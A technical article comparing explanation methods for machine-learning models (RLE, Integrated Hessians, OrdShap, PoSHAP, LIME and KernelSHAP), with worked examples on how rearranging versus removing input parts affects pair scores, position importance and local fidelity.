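| 3 by 3 | 9 | 36 | 139 | 12 |
| 5 by 5 | 25 | 300 | 17 | 40 |
| 6 by 6 | 36 | 630 | 7.9 | 60 |
| 7 by 7 | 49 | 1,176 | 4.3 | 84 |
| 14 by 14 | 196 | 19,110 | 0.3 | 364 |

For 36 patches, LIME would estimate only 37 coefficients, including the intercept. RLE estimates 630, one for each pair of patches, from the same number of model runs. With 49 patches, it has 1,176 pairs and only about four copies for each. The 14 by 14 grid that Cedro and Chlebus used has almost four times as many pairs as RLE has copies. An ordinary regression has no unique solution when pairs outnumber copies, so the result would depend heavily on the penalty.

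There is also less data on each pair than the ratio of copies to pairs suggests. In a shuffled 6 by 6 grid only 60 pairs touch, so any given pair touches in fewer than one copy in ten. Its effect must therefore be estimated from about 480 of the 5,000 copies, and the other 34 patches are arranged differently in each. This noise can easily hide a real effect of one pair. Borisov and Kasneci suggest combining the results of several runs to make the explanations more robust, which seems sensible for any grid near the upper limit. Comparing the runs before combining them would also show how much of the explanation is repeatable.

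Short sentences are much easier because seven words form only 21 pairs, so 2,000 copies provide about 95 for each pair. This advantage disappears quickly as the text grows, since a 50-word paragraph has 1,225 pairs and a 200-word review has 19,900. Treating groups of words as single parts would reduce these numbers, but the explanation would no longer separate the words within a group.

RLE doesn't measure higher-order interactions, which involve three or more parts at once. For example, a face detector might need two eyes and a mouth in the right arrangement, which no single pair of patches would reveal. Borisov and Kasneci acknowledge this limit and leave it to future work with a more complex graph, but the number of coefficients would make it hard to remove. There are 7,140 groups of three among 36 patches and 18,424 among 49, so estimating them all would take far more copies, or a way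 to choose in advance which groups to consider.

RLE also doesn't work on tables, because their columns have no spatial relationships. Two columns may be next to each other only because someone saved them in that order. Swapping values between columns would make no sense either, since a loan applicant with an income of 52,000 and an age of 38 would become one with an income of 38 and an age of 52,000.

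### From pairs to one score per part

The full RLE explanation is a matrix of pair scores. Borisov and Kasneci average each part's row to get an ordinary attribution for that part. This makes the result easy to compare with LIME or SHAP, but loses much of the detail in the pair scores.

Most of the pairs in the average aren't adjacent in the original input. A patch in the middle of a 6 by 6 grid has four neighbours (a corner patch has two), but its attribution averages its scores with all 35 other patches. It touches the other 31 only in rearranged copies. A high attribution can therefore mean that a patch raises the score when it is next to patches it doesn't touch in the original photograph.

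Averaging also dilutes strong effects. If one pair has a coefficient of 0.35 and every other pair has zero, each patch in that pair gets an attribution of about 0.01. Opposite effects can cancel out. A patch that raises the score by 0.2 next to one neighbour and lowers it by 0.2 next to another gets an attribution of zero, the same as a patch with no effect. RLE users can catch both problems by looking at the matrix before relying on the averages.

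Borisov and Kasneci note that, in their image examples, RLE's explanations are less noisy than the other methods' and rank almost every part of the picture as positive or negative. Averaging alone could produce both features. An average of 35 coefficients is smoother than a single coefficient, and it equals zero only if all 35 are zero or cancel out. A nonzero average for almost every part is therefore weak evidence that all those parts matter.

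The signs of the attributions can also mislead, because the surrogate's formula has no intercept, the constant term that would absorb the model's average score. Suppose the model gives 0.3 to every ordinary shuffle of a 6 by 6 grid. Each shuffled copy has exactly 60 pairs of touching patches, so a coefficient of 0.005 for every pair fits the scores perfectly. Every patch would then get a positive attribution, even though the arrangement has no effect on the score. With an intercept of 0.3, all of the coefficients could be zero. Many regression packages add an intercept automatically, but a user who wants to interpret the signs should check.

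Unlike SHAP's attributions, RLE's don't add up to a meaningful total, so they are better for ranking the parts of one input than for stating how much each part contributed.

### Neighbours without direction

RLE's matrix records that two parts touch but not which comes first. The phrases "good not bad" and "bad not good" have the same two pairs of neighbours, "good, not" and "not, bad", so the surrogate has to predict the same score for both, even though they have opposite meanings. Reversing a whole sentence never changes its matrix. If the model gives the two versions different scores, the surrogate's best prediction is a score in between.

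The same problem is larger in images. The patches of a square grid have eight arrangements with the same neighbours, because rotating the grid by quarter turns or mirroring it keeps neighbouring patches together. Each patch stays upright, but a patch of sky above a roof might end up below it or to its left. The matrix also doesn't record a patch's absolute position or the distance between patches that don't touch.

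The matrix leaves out direction. Borisov and Kasneci suggest recording it with separate entries for above, below, left and right, but report that the explanations are meaningful without this step. Each pair of patches would then need four coefficients instead of one, which makes 2,520 for 36 patches and 4,704 for 49. With 49 patches, there would be almost as many coefficients as copies.

*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (2019) presents an earlier method that does keep direction. It combines LIME with Aleph, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Highlighting parts of an image can't show whether a classifier depends on the parts being present or on how they are arranged, so the method swaps two parts and records directed relations such as "left of". Its explanation can then state that one part must be to the left of another. Borisov and Kasneci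 describe RLE as, to their knowledge, the first model-agnostic local explanation algorithm based on relationships between input variables, but this method appeared three years before RLE, which makes that claim doubtful.

### RLE and Integrated Hessians

The method that Borisov and Kasneci compare most directly with RLE's pair scores is Integrated Hessians, from Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*. It measures interactions without moving anything. It starts from Integrated Gradients, which gives feature $i$ the attribution

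$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is a baseline such as a blank image. This attribution is itself a function of the input, so the same method can explain it in turn:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = \phi_j\bigl(\phi_i(x)\bigr)$$

Integrated Hessians measures how much feature $j$ affected the importance of feature $i$. Suppose a network gives a high output when exactly one of two features is on, and a low output otherwise. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions when both features are on as when both are off. Integrated Hessians distinguishes these cases because it assigns a negative interaction to the features when both are on.

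The approach also gives intuitive results on some sentences. Janizek and colleagues explained how two sentiment classifiers scored "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT gave it a 98.2% probability of being positive, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction even though "bad" is a negative word. A simpler convolutional network gave it a 97.6% probability of being negative. Most of its interactions were negative, such as "movie, not" and "movie, bad", so the pair scores help explain why the two models disagreed.

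Borisov and Kasneci tried both methods on the sentence "I do not like their customer support", again with DistilBERT. Integrated Hessians gave "like, their" as the most negative pair. RLE gave "not" as the most negative word, and its notable pairs were "not, support" and "do, not".

RLE may have found an important word, "not", rather than an important relationship between words. Its answer looks better at first than the odd-seeming pair "like, their" because "not" makes the sentence negative, but the two methods' pair scores measure different things. RLE's surrogate has no separate term for a single word, so if the classifier's score changes whenever "not" is missing, that effect has to appear in the pairs that contain "not". Integrated Hessians keeps each word's own effect in a separate entry, $\Gamma_{ii}$, so a word that is strongly negative by itself needn't appear in the most negative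 pair.

"Not" and "support" are also four places apart in the original sentence, so their pair score comes from altered copies that put them together. The pair a reader would probably expect, "not, like", isn't among the pairs reported for either method. But an explanation that makes sense to a reader doesn't necessarily describe the model accurately. DistilBERT could depend on "like, their" for reasons unrelated to how people read the sentence.

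RLE and Integrated Hessians both give symmetric scores, and Borisov and Kasneci cite Integrated Hessians to support this choice, but the similarity is superficial. Integrated Hessians keeps the words in place, so the score for "not" and "bad" always refers to those words in their original order. Its symmetry means only that the order of the two differentiations doesn't affect the result. RLE gets its symmetry by combining copies that contain "not bad" with copies that contain "bad not", which assumes much more about how the model works.

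The practical differences are clearer:

| | RLE | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Runs it and reads the score | Needs its derivatives |
| Baseline | None | One, or an average over several |
| Word or patch order | Changes it | Leaves it alone |
| Each part's own effect | Mixed into the pair scores | Separate |
| Total of the scores | No fixed meaning | Output minus baseline output |

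Integrated Hessians needs second derivatives, but those of ReLU, the activation function in many networks, are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation when they compute the explanation, which doesn't require retraining. Borisov and Kasneci object that the method needs a lot of memory. This is a fair point for images, since a 224 by 224 image has more than a billion pairs of pixels. RLE avoids the problem by working with a few dozen patches, but it doesn't show what happens inside them.

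The evidence for Integrated Hessians is also stronger. Borisov and Kasneci point out that there is no agreed way to evaluate relational explanations, because nobody knows the true interactions inside a trained network. Janizek and colleagues partly avoided this problem by generating artificial data from interactions they had chosen. In two such datasets, Integrated Hessians ranked the interactions more accurately than the methods they compared it with. Their data were tables of random numbers, which RLE can't process, but a similar test for RLE would be easy to build. It could use artificial sentences and a classifier that gives a high score only when two particular words are next to each other.

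## How to separate a part's content from its position

RLE removes and rearranges parts in a single step, so its scores don't separate the effects of the two changes on the prediction. OrdShap, a method by Hill and colleagues, makes these changes in separate steps and scores content and position separately. It works on sequences such as sentences and hospital records.

### What a fixed order hides

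LIME and KernelSHAP switch some parts off and leave the others where they were. A part's attribution therefore measures what it contributed in its original position. The same part could have contributed much less in another position, and the attribution would not show this.

Hill and colleagues' hospital model takes as input a list of codes for the laboratory tests, medications and infusions from a patient's first 12 hours in intensive care. The model predicted a short stay for one patient, but reordering the record often changed the prediction. KernelSHAP gave this patient's bedside glucose test a high attribution, which could mean either that the test itself mattered to the model or that its position near the end of the record did.

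According to OrdShap, the glucose test mattered mainly because of its position. This is plausible, since the test is routine and reveals little about how ill someone is. KernelSHAP gave potassium chloride a relatively low attribution, but OrdShap gave its content a high score in favour of a short stay, with slightly less effect when the drug came later. This also makes clinical sense, because the drug usually treats a fairly minor deficiency.

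However, this example covers only one patient, and a medically plausible explanation is weak evidence about what a network computed. The direction of the glucose result is also puzzling, because Hill and colleagues write that a late glucose test points to a longer stay, but positive scores in this example count towards a shorter one. A late position should then have lowered KernelSHAP's score, unless "high" refers to the size of a negative score.

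### Shuffle first, then remove

OrdShap starts by changing what a Shapley value is calculated from. Instead of $v(S)$, the model's score with only the parts in $S$ present, it uses $v(S, \sigma)$, the score after two steps:

1. Put all the parts in a new order $\sigma$.
2. Replace every part outside $S$ with a baseline value, in its new place.

For the sentence "The new design is awful", the new order might be "Design awful the is new". If $S$ contains only "awful", "is" and "new", the model receives "___ awful ___ is new", where each blank is a mask. If the order doesn't change, $v(S, \sigma)$ is the ordinary $v(S)$.

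Removing parts before shuffling the rest would keep each part from appearing in every position equally often. If only one part remained, for example, it would have nothing to swap with and would always stay in its original position.

The main result is a table with a row for each part and a column for each position. For a sequence of $d$ parts, the score of part $i$ at position $\ell$ is

$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{(d-1)!} \sum_{\sigma:\; i \text{ at } \ell} \phi_i(\sigma)$$

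where $\phi_i(\sigma)$ is the part's ordinary Shapley value in the sequence with order $\sigma$. In words, OrdShap fixes part $i$ at position $\ell$, shuffles everything else in every possible way, and averages the part's Shapley value.

Two numbers summarise each row. Value importance is the mean of the row, and position importance is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores against position:

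$$\bar{\gamma}_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{\ell} \gamma_{i,\ell}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell} (\ell - \bar{\ell})(\gamma_{i,\ell} - \bar{\gamma}_i)}{\sum_{\ell} (\ell - \bar{\ell})^2}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the middle position. A positive slope means that the part pushes the score up more, or down less, the later it comes.

A straight line can miss a positional effect entirely. If a word matters only in the middle of a sentence, its scores rise and then fall, and the line's slope is zero. The full row of scores would show this pattern, but the faster of OrdShap's two algorithms calculates only the summaries.

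### Hats, gloves and a bag

Hill and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game. A player draws items one at a time, and an item counts only if a bag came before it. A hat is worth 3, a pair of gloves is worth 2, and a bag or a single glove is worth nothing. The sequence to explain is hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove.

This sequence is worth 0, because all the hats come before the bag and two right gloves don't make a pair. Removing items can't change that, so every ordinary Shapley value is also 0. The hats and the bag look as useless as the gloves, but the hats would have been worth 9 if the bag had come first.

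When a hat comes after the bag, the two produce 3 points that neither can produce alone, so OrdShap gives each 1.5. If a hat is at position $\ell$, the bag is equally likely to be in any of the other five positions, so it comes before the hat in $(\ell - 1)/5$ of the orders. The hat's score is therefore $1.5(\ell - 1)/5$. The bag gets 1.5 for each hat after it. When the bag is at position $\ell$, an average of $3(6 - \ell)/5$ hats come after it, so its score is $4.5(6 - \ell)/5$.

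| Item | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hats and the bag now have positive scores, and the slopes show that hats are better late and the bag is better early. The paper's text attributes the strongly negative slope to the hats, but under its formula that slope belongs to the bag. The conference slides by Hill and colleagues are consistent with the formula, since they describe a positive position importance as "more important when later in the sequence".

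The example also shows that the summaries are easy to misread. The value importances add up to 4.5 (three hats at 0.75 each plus the bag at 2.25), which is the average worth of the six items over all orders, but the actual sequence is worth 0. Value importance therefore explains the model's average output over every shuffle of the input, not the user's original prediction. For the hospital patient, the model made the opposite prediction for many of those shuffles.

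Position importance also doesn't measure how much the prediction would change if a part moved. Moving the first hat to the end of the sequence would raise its worth from 0 to 3. Multiplying the hat's slope of 0.3 by five places gives a rise of only 1.5, because half the credit goes to the bag. The actual change can be measured by moving the part and running the model.

The scores also don't show what a part's position depends on. A hat needs to come after the bag, but its row shows only that later is better. The opposite slopes of the hats and the bag hint at this dependence, but they would be hard to spot in a record of 150 codes.

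### The link to Sanchez-Bergantiños values

Shapley's original theory deals with groups whose members have no order. In 1997 Sanchez and Bergantiños extended it to games in which the payoff depends on the order of the players. Their value measures what a player adds to a queue of other players, averaged over every possible queue and every place in it where the player could join.

The Sanchez-Bergantiños value is the only value with four properties. The players' shares add up to the average payoff over all orders of the full queue, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and a player's share in two combined games is the sum of their shares in each. Hill and colleagues proved that value importance is the Sanchez-Bergantiños value of a game based on the model's scores, so it has all four properties.

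The proof doesn't cover position importance. A straight-line slope is a reasonable summary of a row, but it hasn't been proved to be the only valid one, and another summary could rank the parts differently.

The proof shows that value importance is the same as an ordinary Shapley value if the model's score for each subset is first averaged over all orders. KernelSHAP can therefore calculate value importance without changing its regression.

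### Two algorithms and their cost

An exact calculation requires running the model on every subset of parts in every order. For ten parts, that is 1,024 subsets times 3,628,800 orders, or about 3.7 billion runs. Hill and colleagues offer two approximations.

For each part, the sampling algorithm draws random orders and random subsets, measures how much the score changes when the part is masked, and stores the result under the part's position in that order. This estimates the whole table, but a record of 150 codes has 22,500 cells to fill, and each order provides data for only one.

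The least-squares algorithm estimates all the parts together. It draws $K$ subsets, runs the model on each in $L$ different orders, and uses KernelSHAP's weights to fit the value importances and then the slopes. This takes about $KL$ runs, while sampling takes a multiple of $dKL$.

| Average time per explanation | KernelSHAP | OrdShap, least squares | OrdShap, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.68 s | 27 s | 23 min |
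| MIMIC-III, death | 0.17 s | 5.5 s | 9 min |
| eICU, length of stay | 0.69 s | 29 s | 41 min |
| eICU, death | 0.21 s | 5.5 s | 16 min |
| IMDB film reviews | 1.85 s | 55 s | 11 min |

These times are for small models on one A100 graphics processor. Least squares is 26 to 42 times slower than KernelSHAP, which is acceptable for a single patient but takes a lot of computing time for a whole hospital. Sampling is practical only for a few cases that need close examination.

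The pseudocode in the July 2025 preprint has two mistakes that need correcting before use. The sampling algorithm divides every cell by the total number of samples, although only about one in $d$ samples lands in each cell, so the scores come out $d$ times too small. The least-squares algorithm adds the score of the fully masked input to the total, where the proof subtracts it.

### Experiments on records and reviews

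Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on two public collections of intensive-care records. MIMIC-III covers more than 60,000 stays at one Boston hospital, and eICU covers more than 200,000 stays across the United States. For each collection, they trained small BERT models (a type of language model) to predict death and length of stay. They removed numbers such as drug doses from the codes in these records, so a part's content is mostly which drug or test it was, without the dose or result. They also tested OrdShap on IMDB film reviews with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, treating each sentence as one part.

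The experiments compared OrdShap's explanations of 200 test cases per model with those from KernelSHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (another method that works backwards through the network) and LOCO (which leaves out one part at a time), and with random scores.

The test of position importance moved the parts with the largest negative scores to the front and those with the largest positive scores to the end. If the scores are right, the model should become more confident in its original prediction. The table gives the area under the curve of the model's confidence against the number of parts moved.

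| Model | OrdShap | Best other method | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

OrdShap's lead is large on the eICU models, where the standard errors are below 0.025, so position importance contains information about order. But on the film reviews, the lead is about as large as the standard error.

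Outperforming these methods isn't much of an achievement, though, because a positive LIME score isn't meant to indicate that a part should move to the end, and the other methods did little better than random scores. A harder test would have been to compare OrdShap with a simple method that moves each part to the front, then to the end, and compares the two outputs. That method needs only two runs per part, and the experiments don't show whether OrdShap's thousands of extra runs give better results.

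The test of value importance either kept only the highest-ranked parts or masked them, then shuffled the sequence and checked whether the model still made its original prediction. OrdShap did best in nine of ten comparisons, and KernelSHAP did best in the other, on film reviews. Most of the margins were tiny. With only the top parts kept, OrdShap led the next-best method by 0.001 to 0.007, with standard errors of about 0.01. Its largest lead was on the eICU length-of-stay model, where masking its top parts reduced agreement with the original prediction to 0.573, compared with 0.614 for DeepLIFT (standard errors 0.028 and 0.025).

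All the methods explained the same cases, so a paired comparison might show that these small differences are reliable, but the paper doesn't report one. The shuffling also favours OrdShap, because value importance is an average over shuffles. For someone who only needs to rank parts by content, KernelSHAP seems nearly as good and much faster.

### A test with known answers

Hill and colleagues also built 200 artificial sequences of ten tokens, for which they knew exactly what each token was worth at position $i$:

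| Token | Worth |
|---|---|
| A | $0.1i^2 + 2$ |
| B | $0.1i^2$ |
| C | 2 |
| D | 0 |

Three more tokens were worth the negative of A, B and C, respectively. One model summed the worth of the ten tokens, and another also mapped the sum to the range from 0 to 1. On a plot of value importance against position importance, OrdShap separated all seven kinds of token. The other methods couldn't, because a single number per token can't distinguish an A early in the sequence from a more valuable token whose worth doesn't depend on position.

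This is the strongest evidence for OrdShap because the right answer is known, but the test is easy. Each token's worth depends on its own position and not on the other tokens. Real sentences are more like the game with the bag, where a part's worth depends on what came before it. The positional effect in the test also either only grows or only shrinks along the sequence, which suits a straight-line slope.

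The test also shows that the name "value importance" is slightly misleading. Value importance measures what a part contributes in an average position, not what it would contribute if position didn't matter. In the model that simply adds, if a masked token is worth 0, B gets a value importance of 3.85, the average of $0.1i^2$ over the ten positions. C gets only 2, even though its worth doesn't depend on position.

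### Earlier methods for position

Hill and colleagues describe PoSHAP as the most closely related earlier method. In *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*, Dickinson and Meyer (2022) used it on models that predict the properties of peptides, short chains of amino acids. They ran ordinary KernelSHAP on every peptide in a test set, then averaged the attributions for each amino acid at each position to produce a heatmap for the whole set. PoSHAP never reorders the amino acids in a peptide.

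In a model that predicts a peptide's collisional cross section (roughly, how large it appears in an ion mobility spectrometer), the amino acid histidine had its highest scores at the start of the chain, which agreed with earlier laboratory work. But a heatmap reflects the model as well as the chemistry, and one of the three kinds of model that Dickinson and Meyer trained on these data didn't show the pattern.

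PoSHAP takes much less computation than OrdShap and doesn't need scrambled inputs. However, it compares different peptides, while OrdShap moves the same part through the same sequence. Peptides with histidine in first place may also differ from those with histidine in fifth place in their other amino acids, which could account for some of the difference in scores. PoSHAP also needs many examples of every part in every position. That is realistic for 20 amino acids in chains of 8 to 10, but in hospital records most cells of the heatmap would have very few examples.

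Hill and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, OrdShap is the first method to separate the effects of value and position. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (Lu and Datta, 2022) had already used Shapley values to explain how language models respond to word order. Hill and colleagues don't cite this paper or compare OrdShap with its method, so the claim to be first needs at least some qualification.

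### Baselines and impossible orders

OrdShap still has to replace a removed part with something. Hill and colleagues used the model's mask token for the records and reviews, and a different replacement could change both kinds of importance. In the game, if a hat replaced each removed item, every hat would score zero in every position because the replacement would be identical to the original.

Unlike KernelSHAP, OrdShap shuffles the parts, so most of the sequences it feeds to the model are both full of gaps and in an order that would never occur. A drug can come before the test that led a doctor to prescribe it, and a review can open with "But the ending makes up for it". Any odd outputs the model produces for such inputs become part of the position scores.

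Hill and colleagues extend the method to records with several visits. The extension treats all positions within a visit as one, so the scores no longer depend on the order of codes within the visit. But it still runs the model on every kind of shuffle, including those that move a code from the last visit to the first. A user could allow only medically plausible orders, but this would break the link to the Sanchez-Bergantiños value, because that link depends on giving every order equal weight.

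## What each kind of perturbation does to local fidelity

LIME, KernelSHAP and RLE all fit a simple surrogate to a model's outputs, so their attributions describe the model only as well as the surrogate matches it. This match, called local fidelity, can be good in one neighbourhood of the input and bad in another, so calling an explanation "locally faithful" means little without specifying the neighbourhood.

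In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues required an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input. What counts as near depends on how the user makes and weights altered copies of the input. They also pointed out that local fidelity doesn't imply global fidelity, since a feature that matters across a dataset may not matter for one prediction.

### Measuring the fit

A common measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate explains:

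$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's output on altered copy $i$, $g(x_i)$ is the surrogate's, and $\bar f$ is the model's average output over the copies. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses this measure on perturbed samples around the input.

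$R^2$ depends on how much the outputs vary as well as on the size of the errors. A typical error of 0.05 gives a high $R^2$ if the model's scores range from 0 to 1, and a low one if the scores barely vary, so it helps to report the typical error too, as *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) does.

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists several possible causes of a poor fit: sampling that fails to produce meaningful copies, a surrogate that is too simple, and an inadequate representation of the features. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* addresses the first two with HF-LIME, which draws copies from a ball around the input and fits a curved surrogate instead of a straight one. HF-LIME's errors were significantly lower than LIME's on all the datasets tested, but because it changes both the sampling and the surrogate, the comparison doesn't show which change helped more.

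A surrogate can also overfit a small number of copies, which makes its fit look better than it is. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, recommend the usual machine-learning practice of fitting on some of the copies and checking on others. As far as they knew, implementations of LIME didn't do this. The risk of overfitting is greater for RLE, which estimates hundreds of coefficients for one image.

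### Eight methods as one procedure

Han and colleagues showed that eight popular explanation methods all solve the same problem:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Each method alters the input $x_0$ at random with $\xi$ and chooses the surrogate $g$ with the smallest average loss $\ell$. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ sets the neighbourhood, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of allowed surrogates, which are linear for all eight methods. The loss must be zero only when the surrogate and the model agree throughout the neighbourhood.

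| Method | Neighbourhood | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Input plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with the number close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Random parts switched off, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
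| KernelSHAP | Random parts switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One part switched off at a time | Drops in output |

Two of these methods can give different explanations of the same prediction without either being wrong, because they approximate the model on different sets of inputs.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already reached a similar result from the evaluation side. They scored an attribution vector $\phi$ by its infidelity:

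$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $I$ is the change to the input. The attributions predict a change in the score, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. If $I$ is a tiny step in one feature, the best possible explanation is the gradient. If $I$ sets one feature to zero, the best explanation is occlusion, and if it removes random subsets with the Shapley weights, the best explanation is the Shapley values (after multiplying by the input in both cases). Anyone who chooses the perturbations for such a test has therefore largely chosen the winner.

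All eight methods use strong perturbation, since they add noise to the input, scale it or switch parts of it off. The general formula also covers weak perturbation, because $\xi$ can be a rearrangement.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation is faithful on every neighbourhood, unless the model is itself as simple as the surrogate. They measure how far the model is from the nearest surrogate by

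$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x)$$

which is the worst error of the best surrogate when it has to cover all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood on which its worst error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

To prove this, let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the input where the error of the surrogate $g^*$ is largest, and let the new neighbourhood be the line segment from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$. The worst error of $g^*$ on this segment is its error at $x_{\text{adv}}$. This can't be smaller than $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, because $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the smallest worst-case error that any allowed surrogate can achieve.

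The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood may extend far from the original input, to a point no user cares about, and the bound applies to the worst error there, which could be much larger than the average. The theorem also doesn't show that any two particular neighbourhoods conflict, so a surrogate fitted to removals could in principle do well on rearrangements too.

The experiments are more useful here because they compare neighbourhoods that people use in practice. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from World Health Organization data and explained 100 of its predictions. They then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the explanation is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when those features were set to zero, while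 SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when Gaussian noise was added instead. The pattern was the same on a dataset of credit applications. All the features were continuous and tabular, so the experiments don't show how large the reversal would be for patches or words.

### Recovering a model that is already simple

To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose a sanity check called model recovery. If the model belongs to the surrogate's class, the explanation should reproduce the model exactly for some noise distribution.

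Suppose a model is $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input is $(4, 1)$. Methods that add continuous noise return the weights, 3 and 2. The removal methods LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input return each weight multiplied by its feature, 12 and 2. Han and colleagues count this as a failure to recover the model, and they confirmed it with a linear regression on the life-expectancy data. But someone who wants to know how much each feature added to this score, relative to zero, would prefer 12 and 2.

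Han and colleagues also give a more damaging example, in which a model's output is $\sin(\pi x)$ and the input is $x = 1$. The output is 0 whether the feature is present or absent, so removal gives the feature an attribution of 0, even though the output changes steeply around $x = 1$. Adding more copies would not help, because switching the feature on and off never tests the values in between. For continuous inputs, they therefore recommend methods that add noise.

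They recommend removal methods for inputs that are truly on or off. They found none of the eight methods suitable for discrete inputs with more than two values, and they suggest designing new ones. Words are inputs of this kind, since any of thousands could fill a given place.

#### When the surrogate's input isn't the model's input

Han and colleagues also require the surrogate and the model to have the same input space. LIME breaks this rule when its surrogate takes a list of ones and zeros while the model takes pixels, which they conclude "is not true function approximation". LIME fits their general formula only because the loss compares the model's output on an altered picture with the surrogate's output on the list.

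For images this is often a mild problem. Once the user fixes the superpixels and the baseline value, each list corresponds to exactly one altered picture. A flexible enough surrogate could therefore match the model on every altered picture, and a poor fit only means that a weighted sum is too simple.

RLE's neighbour table puts a harder limit on fidelity, because different copies, such as a sentence and its reverse, can have the same table. Even a very flexible surrogate can't match the model's scores for both copies if those scores differ. LIME for tabular data has a similar problem by default, since a 0 can stand for any value outside the original's quartile.

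### One sentence, two neighbourhoods

A small example shows how much the neighbourhood matters. Suppose a sentiment model scores a text as follows:

- It starts at 0.2.
- It adds 0.5 if "good" is present.
- It subtracts 0.6 if "not" comes directly before "good".

The sentence "not good film" scores 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.1.

#### Removing words

Replacing words with blanks gives eight possible copies, counting the original:

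| Words left in place | Score |
|---|---|
| None, "not", "film", or "not" and "film" | 0.2 |
| "good", or "good" and "film" | 0.7 |
| "not" and "good", or all three | 0.1 |

The Shapley values are +0.2 for "good", −0.3 for "not" and 0 for "film". "Good" adds 0.5 by itself, but together with "not" it triggers the 0.6 penalty, which the Shapley formula splits equally between the two words. The values sum to −0.1, the difference between the sentence's score and the score of three blanks.

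These attributions are reasonable, but removing words can't show whether the position of "not" matters. Another model that subtracts the 0.6 whenever "not" and "good" are both present, anywhere in the text, would give the same scores on all eight copies, so LIME and SHAP would explain both models identically.

#### Rearranging words

The three words have six possible orders:

| Order | Score | Pairs that touch |
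|---|---|---|
| not good film | 0.1 | not–good, good–film |
| film good not | 0.7 | not–good, good–film |
| film not good | 0.1 | not–good, not–film |
| good not film | 0.7 | not–good, not–film |
| not film good | 0.7 | not–film, good–film |
| good film not | 0.7 | not–film, good–film |

Every copy contains every word, so a surrogate based on word presence has no variation to fit and cannot give any word an attribution. But the scores vary across the six orders, which distinguishes this model from the one that subtracts the 0.6 wherever the words are, since that model would give 0.1 for every order.

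A surrogate on undirected neighbour pairs, such as RLE's, can fit part of this variation, with an $R^2$ of 0.25. The average score is 0.4 when "not" and "good" are adjacent and 0.7 when they aren't, so the pair's effect is −0.3, half the true −0.6. The surrogate treats "not good" and "good not" as the same pair, so it averages a penalty of 0.6 with a penalty of zero.

It also gets the original sentence wrong, predicting 0.4 instead of 0.1. KernelSHAP's surrogate is exact there by design.

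Longer sentences improve the fit, but only up to a point. For a sentence of $n$ different words and the same model, the share of variation explained is

$$R^2 = \frac{n-2}{2(n-1)}$$

This gives 0.44 for ten words and never reaches 0.5. The limit comes from recording pairs without direction, so a more flexible surrogate wouldn't raise it. Recording "not directly before good" as a separate entry would give the correct −0.6 and an $R^2$ of 1. Borisov and Kasneci mention direction as a possible extension, but this example suggests it should be the default for text.

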